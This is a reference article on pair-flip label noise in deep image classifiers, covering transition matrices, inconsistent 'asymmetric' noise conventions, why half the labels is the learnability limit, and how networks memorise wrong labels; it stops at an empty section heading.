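# Pair-Flip Label Noise in Deep Image Classifiers

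## What pair-flip noise is

Label noise means wrong class labels in a training set, such as a photograph of a truck labeled as an automobile. In pair-flip noise, a fixed share of each class carries the label of one other class, its partner class, and no other wrong labels occur. Researchers mostly create this noise themselves by taking a dataset whose labels are nearly all correct and changing some of them by a known rule. They then train a network on the result and measure how the wrong labels affect it.

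### Classifiers, losses and scores

An image classifier here is a deep neural network that takes in pixels and outputs one number $h_i$ per class. The softmax function, $e^{h_i}/\sum_k e^{h_k}$, turns those numbers into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label in the dataset. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The formula doesn't depend on whether the label is right, so if a truck is labeled "automobile", the loss on that image falls only when the network gives "automobile" a higher probability.

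Experimenters corrupt the training labels but not the test labels, so test accuracy is the share of test images for which the network predicts the true class.

Accuracy doesn't show which classes a network classifies poorly, so some papers also report precision and recall. For the class "dog", precision is the share of images predicted as dogs that are dogs, and recall is the share of all dogs that the network predicts as dogs. The same measures apply to a search for wrong labels. In an invented example, a dataset has 3,000 wrong labels and a program flags 1,000 labels, 900 of them correctly. Its flag precision is 90% and its flag recall is 30%. Other methods select examples to trust. Their label precision is the share of selected examples whose labels are right, and their label recall is the share of all correctly labelled examples that they select. Which pair a paper reports matters, because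 in a dataset with 20% wrong labels, picking at random already gives a label precision of 80% but a flag precision of only 20%.

Most of the experiments use three small public datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale and 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, in colour and 32 pixels square, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. Its classes form 20 superclasses of five.

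### The transition matrix

If the chance of a labeling error depends only on an image's true class, a transition matrix T describes the noise pattern completely. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) defines the entry $T_{ij}$ as the probability that an image of true class i carries label j. Each row sums to one, and each diagonal entry is the probability that an image of that class keeps its correct label.

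The matrix for full-cycle pair flip comes from Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, a paper that introduced a training method for noisy labels. Every class loses a share ε of its labels to the next class, and the last class loses its share to the first:

$$T_{\text{pair}}=\begin{pmatrix}1-\varepsilon&\varepsilon&0&\cdots&0\\0&1-\varepsilon&\varepsilon&&0\\\vdots&&\ddots&\ddots&\vdots\\0&&&1-\varepsilon&\varepsilon\\\varepsilon&0&\cdots&0&1-\varepsilon\end{pmatrix}$$

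The usual point of comparison is symmetric noise, which spreads the same share evenly over all the other classes. With c classes:

$$T_{\text{sym}}=\begin{pmatrix}1-\varepsilon&\frac{\varepsilon}{c-1}&\cdots&\frac{\varepsilon}{c-1}\\\frac{\varepsilon}{c-1}&1-\varepsilon&\cdots&\frac{\varepsilon}{c-1}\\\vdots&&\ddots&\vdots\\\frac{\varepsilon}{c-1}&\frac{\varepsilon}{c-1}&\cdots&1-\varepsilon\end{pmatrix}$$

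Here ε is the noise rate, the probability that an image in an affected class has had its label changed.

**Worked example** (arithmetic from the two matrices, not a published result). Take ten classes of 5,000 images, as in CIFAR-10.

- At 45% pair flip, 2,750 images of each class keep their label and 2,250 all go to a single other class.
- At 50% symmetric noise, 2,500 keep their label and about 278 go to each of the nine other classes.

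The symmetric set has more wrong labels in total, but its right labels outnumber any one kind of wrong label by nine to one, compared with about 1.2 to one under pair flip. Dogs come just before frogs in CIFAR-10's class order, so the images labeled "frog" are 2,750 frogs and 2,250 dogs. Each label also gains as many images as it loses, so all ten labels still appear 5,000 times, and counting them would not reveal the noise.

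Han and colleagues make the same comparison with five classes. The true label leads the most common wrong label by 10 percentage points at 45% pair-flip noise and by 37.5 points at 50% symmetric noise, and they call the pair-flip case much harder. They keep the pair-flip rate below 50% because wrong labels outnumber right ones above that rate.

### Patterns that share the name "asymmetric"

Patrini and colleagues used "asymmetric" for any noise whose rates depend on the class. Later papers use it for particular patterns, which differ from paper to paper. The table lists the common ones. Its last column gives the overall noise rate (the share of all training labels that are wrong), computed here from the class counts for ε = 40%.

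| Pattern | Which labels change | Overall noise rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-cycle pair flip | every class to the next one, the last to the first | 40% |
| Disjoint pairs | classes two by two, each to the other | 40% |
| Similar-class flip on CIFAR-10 | truck to automobile, bird to airplane, deer to horse, cat and dog to each other | 20% |
| The same, one-way for cats | as above, but cat to dog only | 16% |
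| Superclass cycle on CIFAR-100 | every class to the next one in its superclass | 40% |

The third and fourth rows are easy to misread. In a similar-class flip only chosen classes lose labels, so "40% asymmetric noise" on CIFAR-10 often means that a fifth of the labels are wrong. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) moved 40% of each affected class along the standard CIFAR-10 pairs and found that 20.1% of the labels they audited were wrong. On CIFAR-100, where the superclass cycle affects every class, the same setting gave 39.9%. A method tested at "40%" on CIFAR-10 therefore faces about half the proportion of wrong labels that it would on CIFAR-100.

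The list of flips varies between papers. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) flips labels between cat and dog in both directions, while Taha, Montavon and Körber (2025), in *Drainage*, flip only cat to dog, which reduces the number of affected classes from five to four. Both papers use the superclass cycle on CIFAR-100. Unlike the full cycle, the similar-class flip also leaves the labels unbalanced. At a 40% flip rate, "automobile" ends up with 7,000 images, 2,000 of them trucks, and "truck" keeps 3,000.

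The word "pair" is also ambiguous. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, call the full cycle "asymmetric-next" and use "asymmetric-pair" for the disjoint pairs, whereas *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) uses "asymmetric (pair) noise" for the similar-class flip. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, use "asymmetric" for a shift to the adjacent class. *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise* (2026), a study of generative models, uses the word the same way in its two-dimensional test. On CIFAR-10, it follows "the standard class-dependent noisy-label protocol", which could describe several rows of the table.

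*Sparse Double Descent* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three types of label noise: symmetric, asymmetric (similar-class flips on CIFAR-10, the superclass cycle on CIFAR-100) and pairflip (the full cycle). It also lists similar-class flips for MNIST, where 2 becomes 7, 3 becomes 8, and 5 and 6 are exchanged.

### When the nominal rate is not the real one

The share of labels that change can be lower than the rate set in the code. Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, flipped labels between five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes at a nominal 50% and changed about 42.5% of them. Some classes appeared in more than one pair, and the code processed the pairs in sequence, so later flips acted on labels that earlier ones had already changed. One of their two lists of pairs was horse–truck, automobile–truck, automobile–dog, frog–ship and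 cat–dog.

The following calculation, which is not in the paper, reconstructs the figure from that list. Airplane, bird and deer appear in no pair and keep all their labels. Horse, frog, ship and cat appear once and lose half their labels. Truck, automobile and dog appear twice, so they lose half their labels in the first step and half of the remainder in the second, for a total loss of 75%. The average over ten classes is (3 × 0 + 4 × 50 + 3 × 75)/10 = 42.5%. The uneven noise is more worrying than the average, because three classes far exceed the nominal rate and keep only a quarter of their correct labels, while three others are untouched. Applying the flips once, from a copy of the original labels, avoids the problem.

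Symmetric noise has a milder version of the same fault. If the program draws the replacement label from all ten classes, one draw in ten returns the original. In one comparison, Sun and colleagues set rates of 10%, 20% and 40% and changed about 9%, 18% and 36% of the labels. Their similar-class flips at the same settings changed 5%, 10% and 20%. They acknowledge that the two conditions therefore differed in the amount of noise as well as its type.

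### Noise that depends on the image

Every pattern so far treats all images of a class alike, so a sharp photograph of a truck is as likely to change label as a blurred one. In instance-dependent noise, each image has its own row of probabilities, and Wei and colleagues write the matrix as T(X), a function of the image X. They list several ways to generate this noise, including making errors more likely near the boundary between two classes, tying errors to parts of the image, and giving different subgroups different error rates. No single matrix describes such noise, which matters for any remedy that relies on knowing T.

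It is also easy to get wrong. Sun and colleagues meant to corrupt the images for which a network's predictions were most uncertain, but their program computed the uncertainty scores in shuffled order and then matched them to the wrong images. They report that the resulting relabelling was effectively random.

### Where the pattern came from

A forerunner of pair-flip noise appeared in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014), which fixed one random permutation of the ten MNIST digits and applied it to each training label with a probability that varied between experiments. The full cycle is the special case where the permutation is "add one". The paper did not claim that a digit and its partner were similar.

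The argument from class similarity came in later work. Patrini and colleagues defended class-dependent noise as an approximation suited to fine-grained categories, such as dog breeds, bird species or narrow types of clothing, where a non-expert cannot tell two classes apart regardless of the image. Han and colleagues then presented pair flipping as a way to imitate fine-grained labelling in which people make mistakes "only within very similar classes". They cited earlier work on crowdsourced fine-grained labels to support a rate as high as 45%.

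The full cycle does not produce realistic confusions on the usual datasets. CIFAR-10 lists its classes alphabetically, so the cycle relabels deer as dog and ship as truck, which might be plausible mistakes, but it also relabels horse as ship, dog as frog and truck as airplane. On MNIST, flipped 0s become 1s, which is a very unlikely misreading. The full cycle does reproduce the concentration of errors on one wrong answer.

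Recent papers still describe pair-flip noise as confusion between similar classes, although this is accurate only if each class's partner is chosen for its similarity. *CARE* (2026) describes the noise as a flip to one visually similar class, and *Federated Learning and Class Imbalances* (2026) as a flip to a "semantically adjacent" class by a fixed permutation. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025), which classifies graph nodes rather than images, justifies the pattern by the confusion between similar classes but then moves each label to the next one in the list.

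### How people actually mislabel images

The best evidence on realism comes from Wei and colleagues, who paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR training images. For CIFAR-10N, three workers labelled each image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced that to 9%. In the "worst" set, 40.21% of the labels are wrong, partly because it uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, even if the other two were right. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image, and 40.20% of the labels were wrong.

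Human labeling errors do concentrate on certain classes. In CIFAR-10N, workers confused trucks and automobiles at a rate of roughly 25–30%, far above other confusions, and mostly mislabeled animals as other animals. In CIFAR-100N, they mislabeled most classes mainly as fewer than four others, and confused snakes and worms with each other around 20% of the time. Workers also preferred "automobile" to "truck" and "horse" to "deer", which gives some support for the direction of the similar-class flips. But the rest of the errors were spread thinly over the remaining classes. Wei and colleagues describe the overall matrix as a mixture of symmetric and asymmetric noise, and their statistical tests indicate that the errors also depend on the individual image.

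The superclass cycle only loosely imitates human labelling errors. It keeps every wrong label inside the superclass of the true class, which rules out about two thirds of the errors people made on CIFAR-100N. Li and colleagues count only 35% of that dataset's wrong labels inside the true superclass. Wei and colleagues' figures imply nearly the same share, with 15% of all labels wrong inside the superclass and 25% wrong outside it. The labelling procedure may explain some of the errors outside the superclass, because workers chose a superclass first and then a class within it. A mistake in the first choice made the label fall outside the true superclass unless they went back.

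Pleiss and colleagues noted that 40% is close to the maximum rate for flips to an adjacent class, and supposed that such a setting "is not too common in practice". Their evidence was indirect. Their method for finding wrong labels missed many of them at 30% and 40% pair-flip noise, yet it lowered the error from 21.4% to 19.8% on real web images from a 50-class subset of the WebVision dataset. They reasoned that the real noise was therefore probably of another kind. This conclusion favors their own method, which could have lowered the error by 1.6 points while still missing a good deal of pair-flip noise.

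The human labels nonetheless support the same conclusion for CIFAR-10, where the strongest confusion is well below 45% and most classes have much weaker confusion. In CIFAR-100N, however, workers chose one particular wrong class more often than the right one for pine trees, shrews and streetcars. Confusion that heavy occurs in particular classes, whereas the full cycle at 45% imposes something close to it on every class at once.

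## Why half the labels is the limit

A classifier trained on noisy labels can at best learn the distribution of those labels. We can find how much pair-flip noise is too much by considering an ideal classifier with unlimited data, which learns the exact probability of each label for each image and always predicts the most probable one. If this classifier gets an image wrong, more data of the same kind won't help.

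### From clean to noisy probabilities

Let $p_k(x)$ be the clean probability of class k, meaning the chance that an image that looks like x really belongs to k. Let $q_k(x)$ be the noisy probability, the chance that the image carries the label k. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, connect the two by adding up every way in which an image can end up with the label k:

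$$q_k(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{c}T_{ik}\,p_i(x)$$

In a full-cycle pair flip there are only two ways. Either the image belongs to k and keeps its label, or it belongs to the class before k and flips into it:

$$q_k(x)=(1-\varepsilon)\,p_k(x)+\varepsilon\,p_{k-1}(x)$$

For the first class, the class before it is the last one.

A sharp photograph that can only be a dog has a clean probability of 1 for "dog". Its noisy probabilities are 1−ε for "dog", ε for "frog" and zero for everything else. The true class is the most probable label exactly when 1−ε > ε, or ε < 0.5. At 45% noise, clear dogs are labelled "dog" 55% of the time and "frog" 45% of the time, so the ideal learner still predicts "dog" for all of them. At 51% noise, it predicts "frog" for all of them. Its accuracy on clear images therefore drops abruptly from 100% to zero as the noise rate passes one half.

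### Why one partner is the worst case

The limit is so low because all the wrong labels agree with each other. If the wrong labels of a class spread evenly over s other classes, each of those classes receives only ε/s, and the true class stays on top while 1−ε > ε/s. Rearranging gives

$$\varepsilon<\frac{s}{s+1}$$

Oyen and colleagues call s the spread of the noise and s/(s+1) its tipping point. With one partner class the tipping point is 1/2, and with two it is 2/3. Symmetric noise has s = c−1, so its tipping point is (c−1)/c, or 90% for ten classes and 99% for a hundred. The number of classes matters only through s, so a full cycle over a hundred classes still has a tipping point of 50%. An uneven split between partner classes lowers the tipping point towards one half. If nine tenths of a class's wrong labels go to one class and the rest to another, the condition becomes 1−ε > 0.9ε, and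 the tipping point is about 53% (calculated here) rather than 67%.

For the noisy probability under class-dependent noise, Oyen and colleagues give a compact formula:

$$q_k(x)=p_k(x)\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon(s+1)}{s}\right)+\frac{\varepsilon}{s}$$

This formula is exact for symmetric noise, and therefore for equal flips between two classes. When each class has fewer partners, the formula holds for class k only at special images, such as those where all the probability outside k falls on the classes that flip into k. For a full cycle over ten classes at ε = 0.4, the ten values it gives for one image add up to 4.2 instead of 1 (a quick check that is not in the paper). The tipping point is still correct, because for a clear image the formula gives the right values for the true class and its partner. For ambiguous images the formula is misleading, because it implies that the classes keep their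 original order at every image until ε reaches one half.

The theory also includes a smooth curve for accuracy on clean test labels, which falls to half its starting value at the tipping point. The steepness of the curve depends on a constant that Oyen and colleagues chose freely, so the theory predicts where accuracy drops but not how sharply.

To test the prediction, the researchers generated points from overlapping bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, one per class, with up to 10 classes in two dimensions and up to 50 in five. Each class had 100 training points and 100 test points. They trained a small network with two hidden layers five times at each setting, using cluster spreads of 1, 2 and 5 and raising the noise from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Accuracy held up and then collapsed at a noise level that depended on the spread but not on the number of classes. With a spread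 of 1, it collapsed at 50%. Steps of this size locate the collapse only roughly, but they easily distinguish 50% from 67% or 90%.

Their tests on real images show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10 they moved a fraction ε of each class's labels to the one, two or five classes most similar to it, as measured by an automatic image fingerprint, so ε is also the overall noise rate. The table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-32, a standard image network, trained after the program CleanLab removed suspect labels from the training set.

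| Wrong classes per true class | Tipping point | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 83.4% | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 86.3% | 73.1% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 83% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 50.7% |

In the first two rows, accuracy falls most between the noise levels on either side of the tipping point. In the third row, it has already fallen a long way at 80%, just below the tipping point, so the tipping point is better read as an upper limit on the noise a network can tolerate than as a level that is safe for a real network. The 4.5% accuracy in the first row is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so the network must be learning the wrong labels systematically.

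In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that a network whose estimated probabilities converge to the true ones reaches the best possible accuracy under symmetric noise up to (c−1)/c. They then trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with full-cycle noise. Each row of the full-cycle noise matrix has only two nonzero entries, so they argued that the problem reduces to a choice between two classes with a limit of 1/2. They report that their networks could reach that limit.

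### How much data the ideal learner replaces

Both results assume unlimited data, an assumption that matters more as the noise approaches the limit. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) measure how much of the original signal remains at each image. For each rival class, they divide the top noisy class's lead over that rival by the top clean class's lead over it, then keep the smallest ratio. If the noise changes which class is on top, this ratio is zero. In their bounds, the extra error due to limited data is proportional to 1/(κ√n), where κ is this signal strength and n is the number of training examples.

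For a clear image under a full cycle, κ works out at 1−2ε. The consequences below are a calculation from their bound and not a published result. To keep the bound where it would be with clean labels, n must grow by a factor of 1/κ²:

- At 20% pair flip, κ is 0.6, and the learner needs about 3 times as many examples.
- At 40% it is 0.2, and the factor is 25.
- At 45% it is 0.1, and the factor is 100.
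- At 50% symmetric noise over ten classes, κ is still 0.44, and the factor is only about 5.

These are worst-case guarantees, and a real network may need far fewer examples. Still, they help explain why 45% pair flip is so much harder than 50% symmetric noise, even though both are below their tipping points. Memorisation, the fitting of individual wrong labels, adds to the difficulty for real networks.

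### Ambiguous images suffer earlier

Everything so far concerns images that can belong to only one class. Now suppose that an image is torn between class k, with clean probability p, and its partner k+1, with probability 1−p. The derivation that follows was made for this reference and assumes at least three classes. No probability flows into k, because the class before it is out of the question. The partner keeps most of its own share and gains part of k's:

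$$q_k=(1-\varepsilon)p,\qquad q_{k+1}=(1-\varepsilon)(1-p)+\varepsilon p$$

The ideal learner predicts k only if the first is larger, which requires

$$p>\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2-3\varepsilon}$$

The threshold is 0.5 without noise and rises to 0.57 at ε = 0.2, 0.75 at ε = 0.4 and 0.85 at ε = 0.45. At ε = 0.5 it reaches 1, so even clear images are at the tipping point.

Suppose a blurred animal is a deer with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. In the CIFAR-10 cycle, "deer" labels flip to "dog" and "dog" labels flip to "frog". At 40% noise, the label probabilities are 0.42 for "deer", 0.46 for "dog" and 0.12 for "frog". The ideal learner predicts "dog", although "deer" is more than twice as likely to be right. The noise has shifted the boundary between the two classes, so some images that are probably deer are classified as dogs.

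The size of the shift depends on the flip pattern, which is another reason to check which pattern "asymmetric" refers to. In a one-way flip, such as truck to automobile, the partner gains labels and loses none, and the same reasoning gives a threshold of 1/(2(1−ε)). If two classes exchange labels at equal rates, gains and losses balance and the threshold stays at 0.5. The table shows how probable class k must be before the ideal learner predicts it over its partner.

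| ε | Full cycle | One-way flip | Equal exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 45% | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

So the two common versions of the similar-class flip on CIFAR-10 differ in more than the number of wrong labels. Flipping cat and dog both ways leaves the boundary between them in place, while flipping only cat to dog moves it a long way. An older result for two classes points in the same direction. Priebe and colleagues cite a 1992 theorem by Lugosi in which noise rates α and β multiply the lowest achievable error by a factor of

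$$1+\frac{2|\alpha-\beta|}{1-2\max(\alpha,\beta)}$$

when the learner doesn't know the rates. Equal rates give a factor of 1. Rates of 40% and zero give a factor of 5.

The shift lowers accuracy more when more images resemble both a class and its partner. The alphabetical cycle on CIFAR-10 probably has few such images, because horses, for example, seldom look like ships. With similar-class flips and the superclass cycle on CIFAR-100, the shift occurs between classes that do look alike.

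Zhu and colleagues proved two theorems about when noise leaves the ideal prediction unchanged. If no image is ambiguous, it does so if and only if the diagonal entry in every row of the transition matrix is larger than all the others. If images may be ambiguous in any way, only symmetric noise below its tipping point leaves the prediction unchanged. The noise rate may vary from image to image, but the wrong labels must spread evenly over all the other classes. Every kind of pair flip fails this second condition, including the equal exchange. For example, an image might have probability 0.40 for one class and 0.35 and 0.25 for two others that exchange labels with each other. At 40% noise, the first class drops to 0.24 and the second to 0.31, so the ideal prediction changes.

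### The assumption that clean labels dominate

Most methods for noisy labels rely on some version of the condition on the diagonal. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels*, call it clean-labels-domination, which means that for each class, the true label is more frequent than any single wrong label. Their theory requires the same for every image. For the full cycle, the condition is ε < 50%.

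As evidence that the assumption is realistic, they cite estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong. These estimates are weaker support than they look, because an overall noise rate is an average, and one wrong label can still outnumber the right one in some classes, as in the human labels for CIFAR-100.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, use "class-preserving" noise, which leaves the most probable class of every image unchanged. They consider this condition almost identical to requiring that clean labels dominate. The two conditions coincide for clear images but can differ for ambiguous ones. At 40% pair flip, clean labels still dominate, but the most probable class for the blurred deer changes from deer to dog. Assuming only that clean labels dominate therefore doesn't rule out shifted boundaries.

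### At 50% and beyond

Toner and Storkey trace the one-half limit to Angluin and Laird, who wrote in 1988 that in two-class learning, errors at this rate "destroy all possible information about membership in the unknown set". With more classes, a full cycle of flips at exactly 50% destroys less information. Images that are clearly dogs are labeled "dog" and "frog" equally often, which rules out the other eight classes. But the labels don't show which of the two is right, because images of frogs would have the same mixture if the cycle ran backwards.

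Above 50%, more images of each class carry the partner class's label than the correct one. At 60%, 40% of dogs are labelled "dog" and 60% are labelled "frog". The dataset would look exactly the same if those animals were really frogs and 40% of frogs had been flipped back to "dog". The same is true of every class in the cycle, so the labels fit a backward cycle at 40%, with every class name moved along by one, as well as they fit a forward cycle at 60%. The ideal learner in effect learns the backward cycle and gets every clear image wrong.

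This is why Han and colleagues wrote that labels beyond the limit "cannot be learned without additional assumptions". Zhou and colleagues described this as a trade-off. A method with no prior knowledge that succeeded where clean labels don't dominate would fail where they do, because it would have to choose the less frequent label. Requiring the diagonal entry of the transition matrix to be the largest resolves the ambiguity by convention. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) describes this requirement as picking out one ordering of the matrix's rows. Without it, there may be as many solutions as orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten classes.

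Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, proved a broader negative result. If the learner knows how common each true class is but not the noise rates, and the noise depends only on the class, then the noisy data determine the best classifier only when there are two equally common classes. For three or more equally common classes, they took a noise matrix that fits the data and built a second by cyclically permuting three classes. Both matrices fit equally well but imply different classifiers.

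Their theorem requires only that the noise matrix have a positive determinant, which is weaker than requiring clean labels to dominate. If clean labels do dominate, the most probable label is still correct for clear images, but it may not be for ambiguous ones. Label probabilities of 0.42, 0.46 and 0.12 could come from the blurred deer at 40% noise, or from a noise-free image that is most likely a dog. To tell these apart, the learner needs other images or outside knowledge of the noise. For example, a known transition matrix can restore the correct order, which is the idea behind loss correction.

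A held-out set with the same noise does not show that the limit has been passed. At 60% full-cycle noise, a perfect classifier agrees with only 40% of the held-out labels, while one that always predicts the partner class agrees with 60%. Toner and Storkey saw this effect in practice when they used noisy held-out labels to decide when to stop training. On MNIST with a class-dependent pattern whose threshold was 33%, noisy labels worked as well as clean ones up to the threshold, but the results diverged immediately above it.

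Below the limit, choosing a model by its accuracy on noisy held-out labels can still lead to a poor choice. With 42% pairwise noise, the decision tree depth that scored best on noisy labels gave a clean accuracy 18 percentage points below that of the best depth. For a neural network on the same data, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same time. Toner and Storkey found this surprising and say their theory doesn't fully explain it.

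### Noise concentrated on particular images

The 50% limit also depends on the errors falling evenly within each class. If they all fall on one group of lookalike images and all point to the same wrong class, an ideal learner misclassifies the whole group once more than half of its labels are wrong. In an invented example, 10% of all labels are wrong and the group makes up just under 20% of the dataset, so slightly more than half of the group's labels are wrong. The learner's accuracy then falls by nearly 20 points, and with 20% noise it could fall by nearly 40. A full cycle at the same rates does not reduce its accuracy on clear images.

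Oyen and colleagues tested this on their Gaussian data with a noise pattern called GapMax, which mostly flips the points whose true class leads the runner-up by the widest margin and gives them the runner-up's label. Accuracy fell significantly at noise levels of only 10% and 20%. Which points were mislabeled mattered more than which wrong labels they received. When every point was equally likely to flip and only the choice of wrong label depended on the point, the results did not differ significantly from those for class-dependent noise. The extra harm from image-dependent noise seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew.

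Their image experiments are less convincing on this point. On CIFAR-10, they made flips depend on how close each image's fingerprint was to that of another class. At 20% noise with one partner class, all four methods they tested scored within two points of their results for class-dependent noise, and two did slightly better. This suggests that noise isn't necessarily worse than a pair flip just because it depends on the image.

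Noise designed to do damage can lower accuracy much more than ordinary noise at the same rate. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on clean labels, found the wrong label that would give each image the highest loss, and flipped the labels of the images where that loss was greatest. The wrong labels formed clusters far from the class boundaries. *BadLabel* then trained a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy. With 20% of labels wrong, the network's best test accuracy during training was 76.8%, compared with 85.2% under symmetric noise and 85.4% under a more usual image-dependent noise. With 40% wrong, it was 58.8%, compared with 79.9% under symmetric noise and 78.9% under the image-dependent noise. It was 85.2% under "asymmetric" noise at a nominal 40%, where the overall noise rate may be only 20%.

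BadLabel is an attack that needs someone who can choose which labels to corrupt. Ordinary human mistakes seem much milder. Zhu and colleagues examined the "worst" human labels for CIFAR-10. They trained one simple classifier on the clean labels and another on the human ones, using features from the pretrained image model DINOv2, and compared the probabilities the two assigned to test images. From this they conjecture that the human errors change the most probable class for at most 4% of images. The estimate relies on both classifiers being accurate, but it suggests that two fifths of a dataset's labels can be wrong while nearly every image remains far from the point where a wrong class becomes the most probable.

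## How test accuracy falls as the noise rises

An ideal learner classifies every clear image correctly until half of a class's labels are wrong, but real networks lose accuracy at much lower noise rates. At 40% full-cycle noise on CIFAR-10, Pleiss and colleagues measured a test error of 43.7% for a ResNet-32 with ordinary training. The same network trained on only the correctly labelled images had an error of 10.8%. Having fewer correctly labelled images therefore explains little of the loss. Most of it comes from memorising the wrong labels, which happens after the network has learned the general pattern.

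### Why the wrong labels come second

The following derivation is simplified and is not a published result. Training with cross-entropy moves the network's output towards each image's label, with a stronger effect when the network gives that label a low probability. Early in training, the network has learned little that distinguishes one dog from another, so the updates from all the dog images act on the same features. At 45% pair flip, 55 of every 100 dog images are labelled "dog" and 45 are labelled "frog". The updates balance once the network gives every dog a probability of 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "frog", so it predicts the true class for all of them.

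At that point the average loss is still about 0.69. To lower it further, the network has to separate the dogs labelled "dog" from the dogs labelled "frog". Features that dogs share can't separate the two groups, so the network has to use accidental details of single images, such as a patch of background. A large network has enough parameters to do this for every image. As it does, the training loss falls towards zero and the predictions on new images get worse.

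*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a version of this for two classes and a small convolutional network. Each artificial image has two patches, one with a signal that identifies the true class and one with random noise unique to that image. In the first stage of training, the signal dominates, and the network assigns every training image to its true class, including the wrongly labelled ones. In the second stage, the correctly labelled images have little loss left, so the wrongly labelled ones contribute more of the gradient, and the network memorises the noise patches of a constant fraction of them. The test error can be close to zero if training stops after the first stage, but it is at least half the smaller of the two flip rates if training continues until the loss converges.

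That bound is loose, since flips of 40% in both directions guarantee an error of only 20%. It also assumes that test images reuse noise patches from the training set, which is meant to imitate backgrounds and other recurring details unrelated to the class. The accompanying experiment provides more direct evidence by training a VGG network, a standard image classifier, to distinguish CIFAR-10's airplanes from its automobiles with a flip probability of 20%. The network's agreement with the wrong labels first dropped and then climbed to 100%. With only two classes, symmetric noise is the same as an equal exchange of labels, so this is evidence about one kind of pair flip but not about the full cycle.

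Measurements with more classes show the same order. Pleiss and colleagues tracked 50 bird images mislabelled "dog" during training on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. For most of training, the network's output for "bird" stayed well above its output for "dog". Sun and colleagues found that after 50 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, a ResNet-18 predicted the true class for 71–79% of the mislabelled training images and the assigned wrong label for only 7–11%.

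Li and colleagues saw both stages in a single run. They took ViT-S, an image network pretrained on the ImageNet dataset, and trained it further on CIFAR-10 with human or symmetric noise. After two epochs, its predictions disagreed with 9.1% of the labels when 8.3% were wrong, and with 39.5% when 39.4% were wrong. After 40 epochs, they disagreed with at most 1.9% of the labels at any noise level, so the network had adopted nearly all the wrong ones. Sun and colleagues' network had run for more than 40 epochs with hardly any memorisation, so the number of epochs alone is a poor guide to which stage a network has reached.

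Some evidence contradicts the usual order, in which networks fit the right labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks learning arithmetic tasks fitted the wrong labels faster than the right ones in the first epochs, and a three-layer network on MNIST behaved similarly. The experiments used full-batch training, in which every update averages over the whole training set. The proposed explanation is that a single wrongly labelled example can affect an update more than a single correctly labelled one. Image classifiers normally train on small random batches, as they did in Han and colleagues' and Li and colleagues' experiments, so the result doesn't overturn the measurements above, but it suggests that the order depends on the training procedure.

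### Ordinary training under the full cycle

The best-known results at 45% noise come from Han and colleagues, who trained a nine-layer convolutional network for 200 epochs. On MNIST, test accuracy rose to a very high level and then gradually declined. The table gives the average accuracy over the last ten epochs of ordinary training.

| Dataset | 45% full cycle | 50% symmetric | 20% symmetric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
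| MNIST | 56.5% | 66.1% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.5% | 48.9% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.0% | 25.2% | 47.6% |

At 45% pair flip, the ordinary network seems to have learned the MNIST digits and then lost much of that ability by memorising wrong labels. Early in training, its accuracy was far above the final 56.5%, and guessing would score only 10%. Han and colleagues comment instead that the network "cannot learn anything", because its accuracy stays at about the share of correct labels.

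Pleiss and colleagues tested a ResNet-32 at the lower rates of full-cycle noise. On CIFAR-10, its test error was 23.7% at 20% noise and 43.7% at 40%, against 9.2% and 10.8% when they trained it on only the correctly labeled images. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 47.1% and 61.8%, against 35.3% and 38.8%. The wrong labels thus raised the error by about 15 and 33 points on CIFAR-10, and by about 12 and 23 points on CIFAR-100. The increase was smaller on CIFAR-100 partly because the network was less accurate on it even without the wrong labels.

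### The (1−ε) rule

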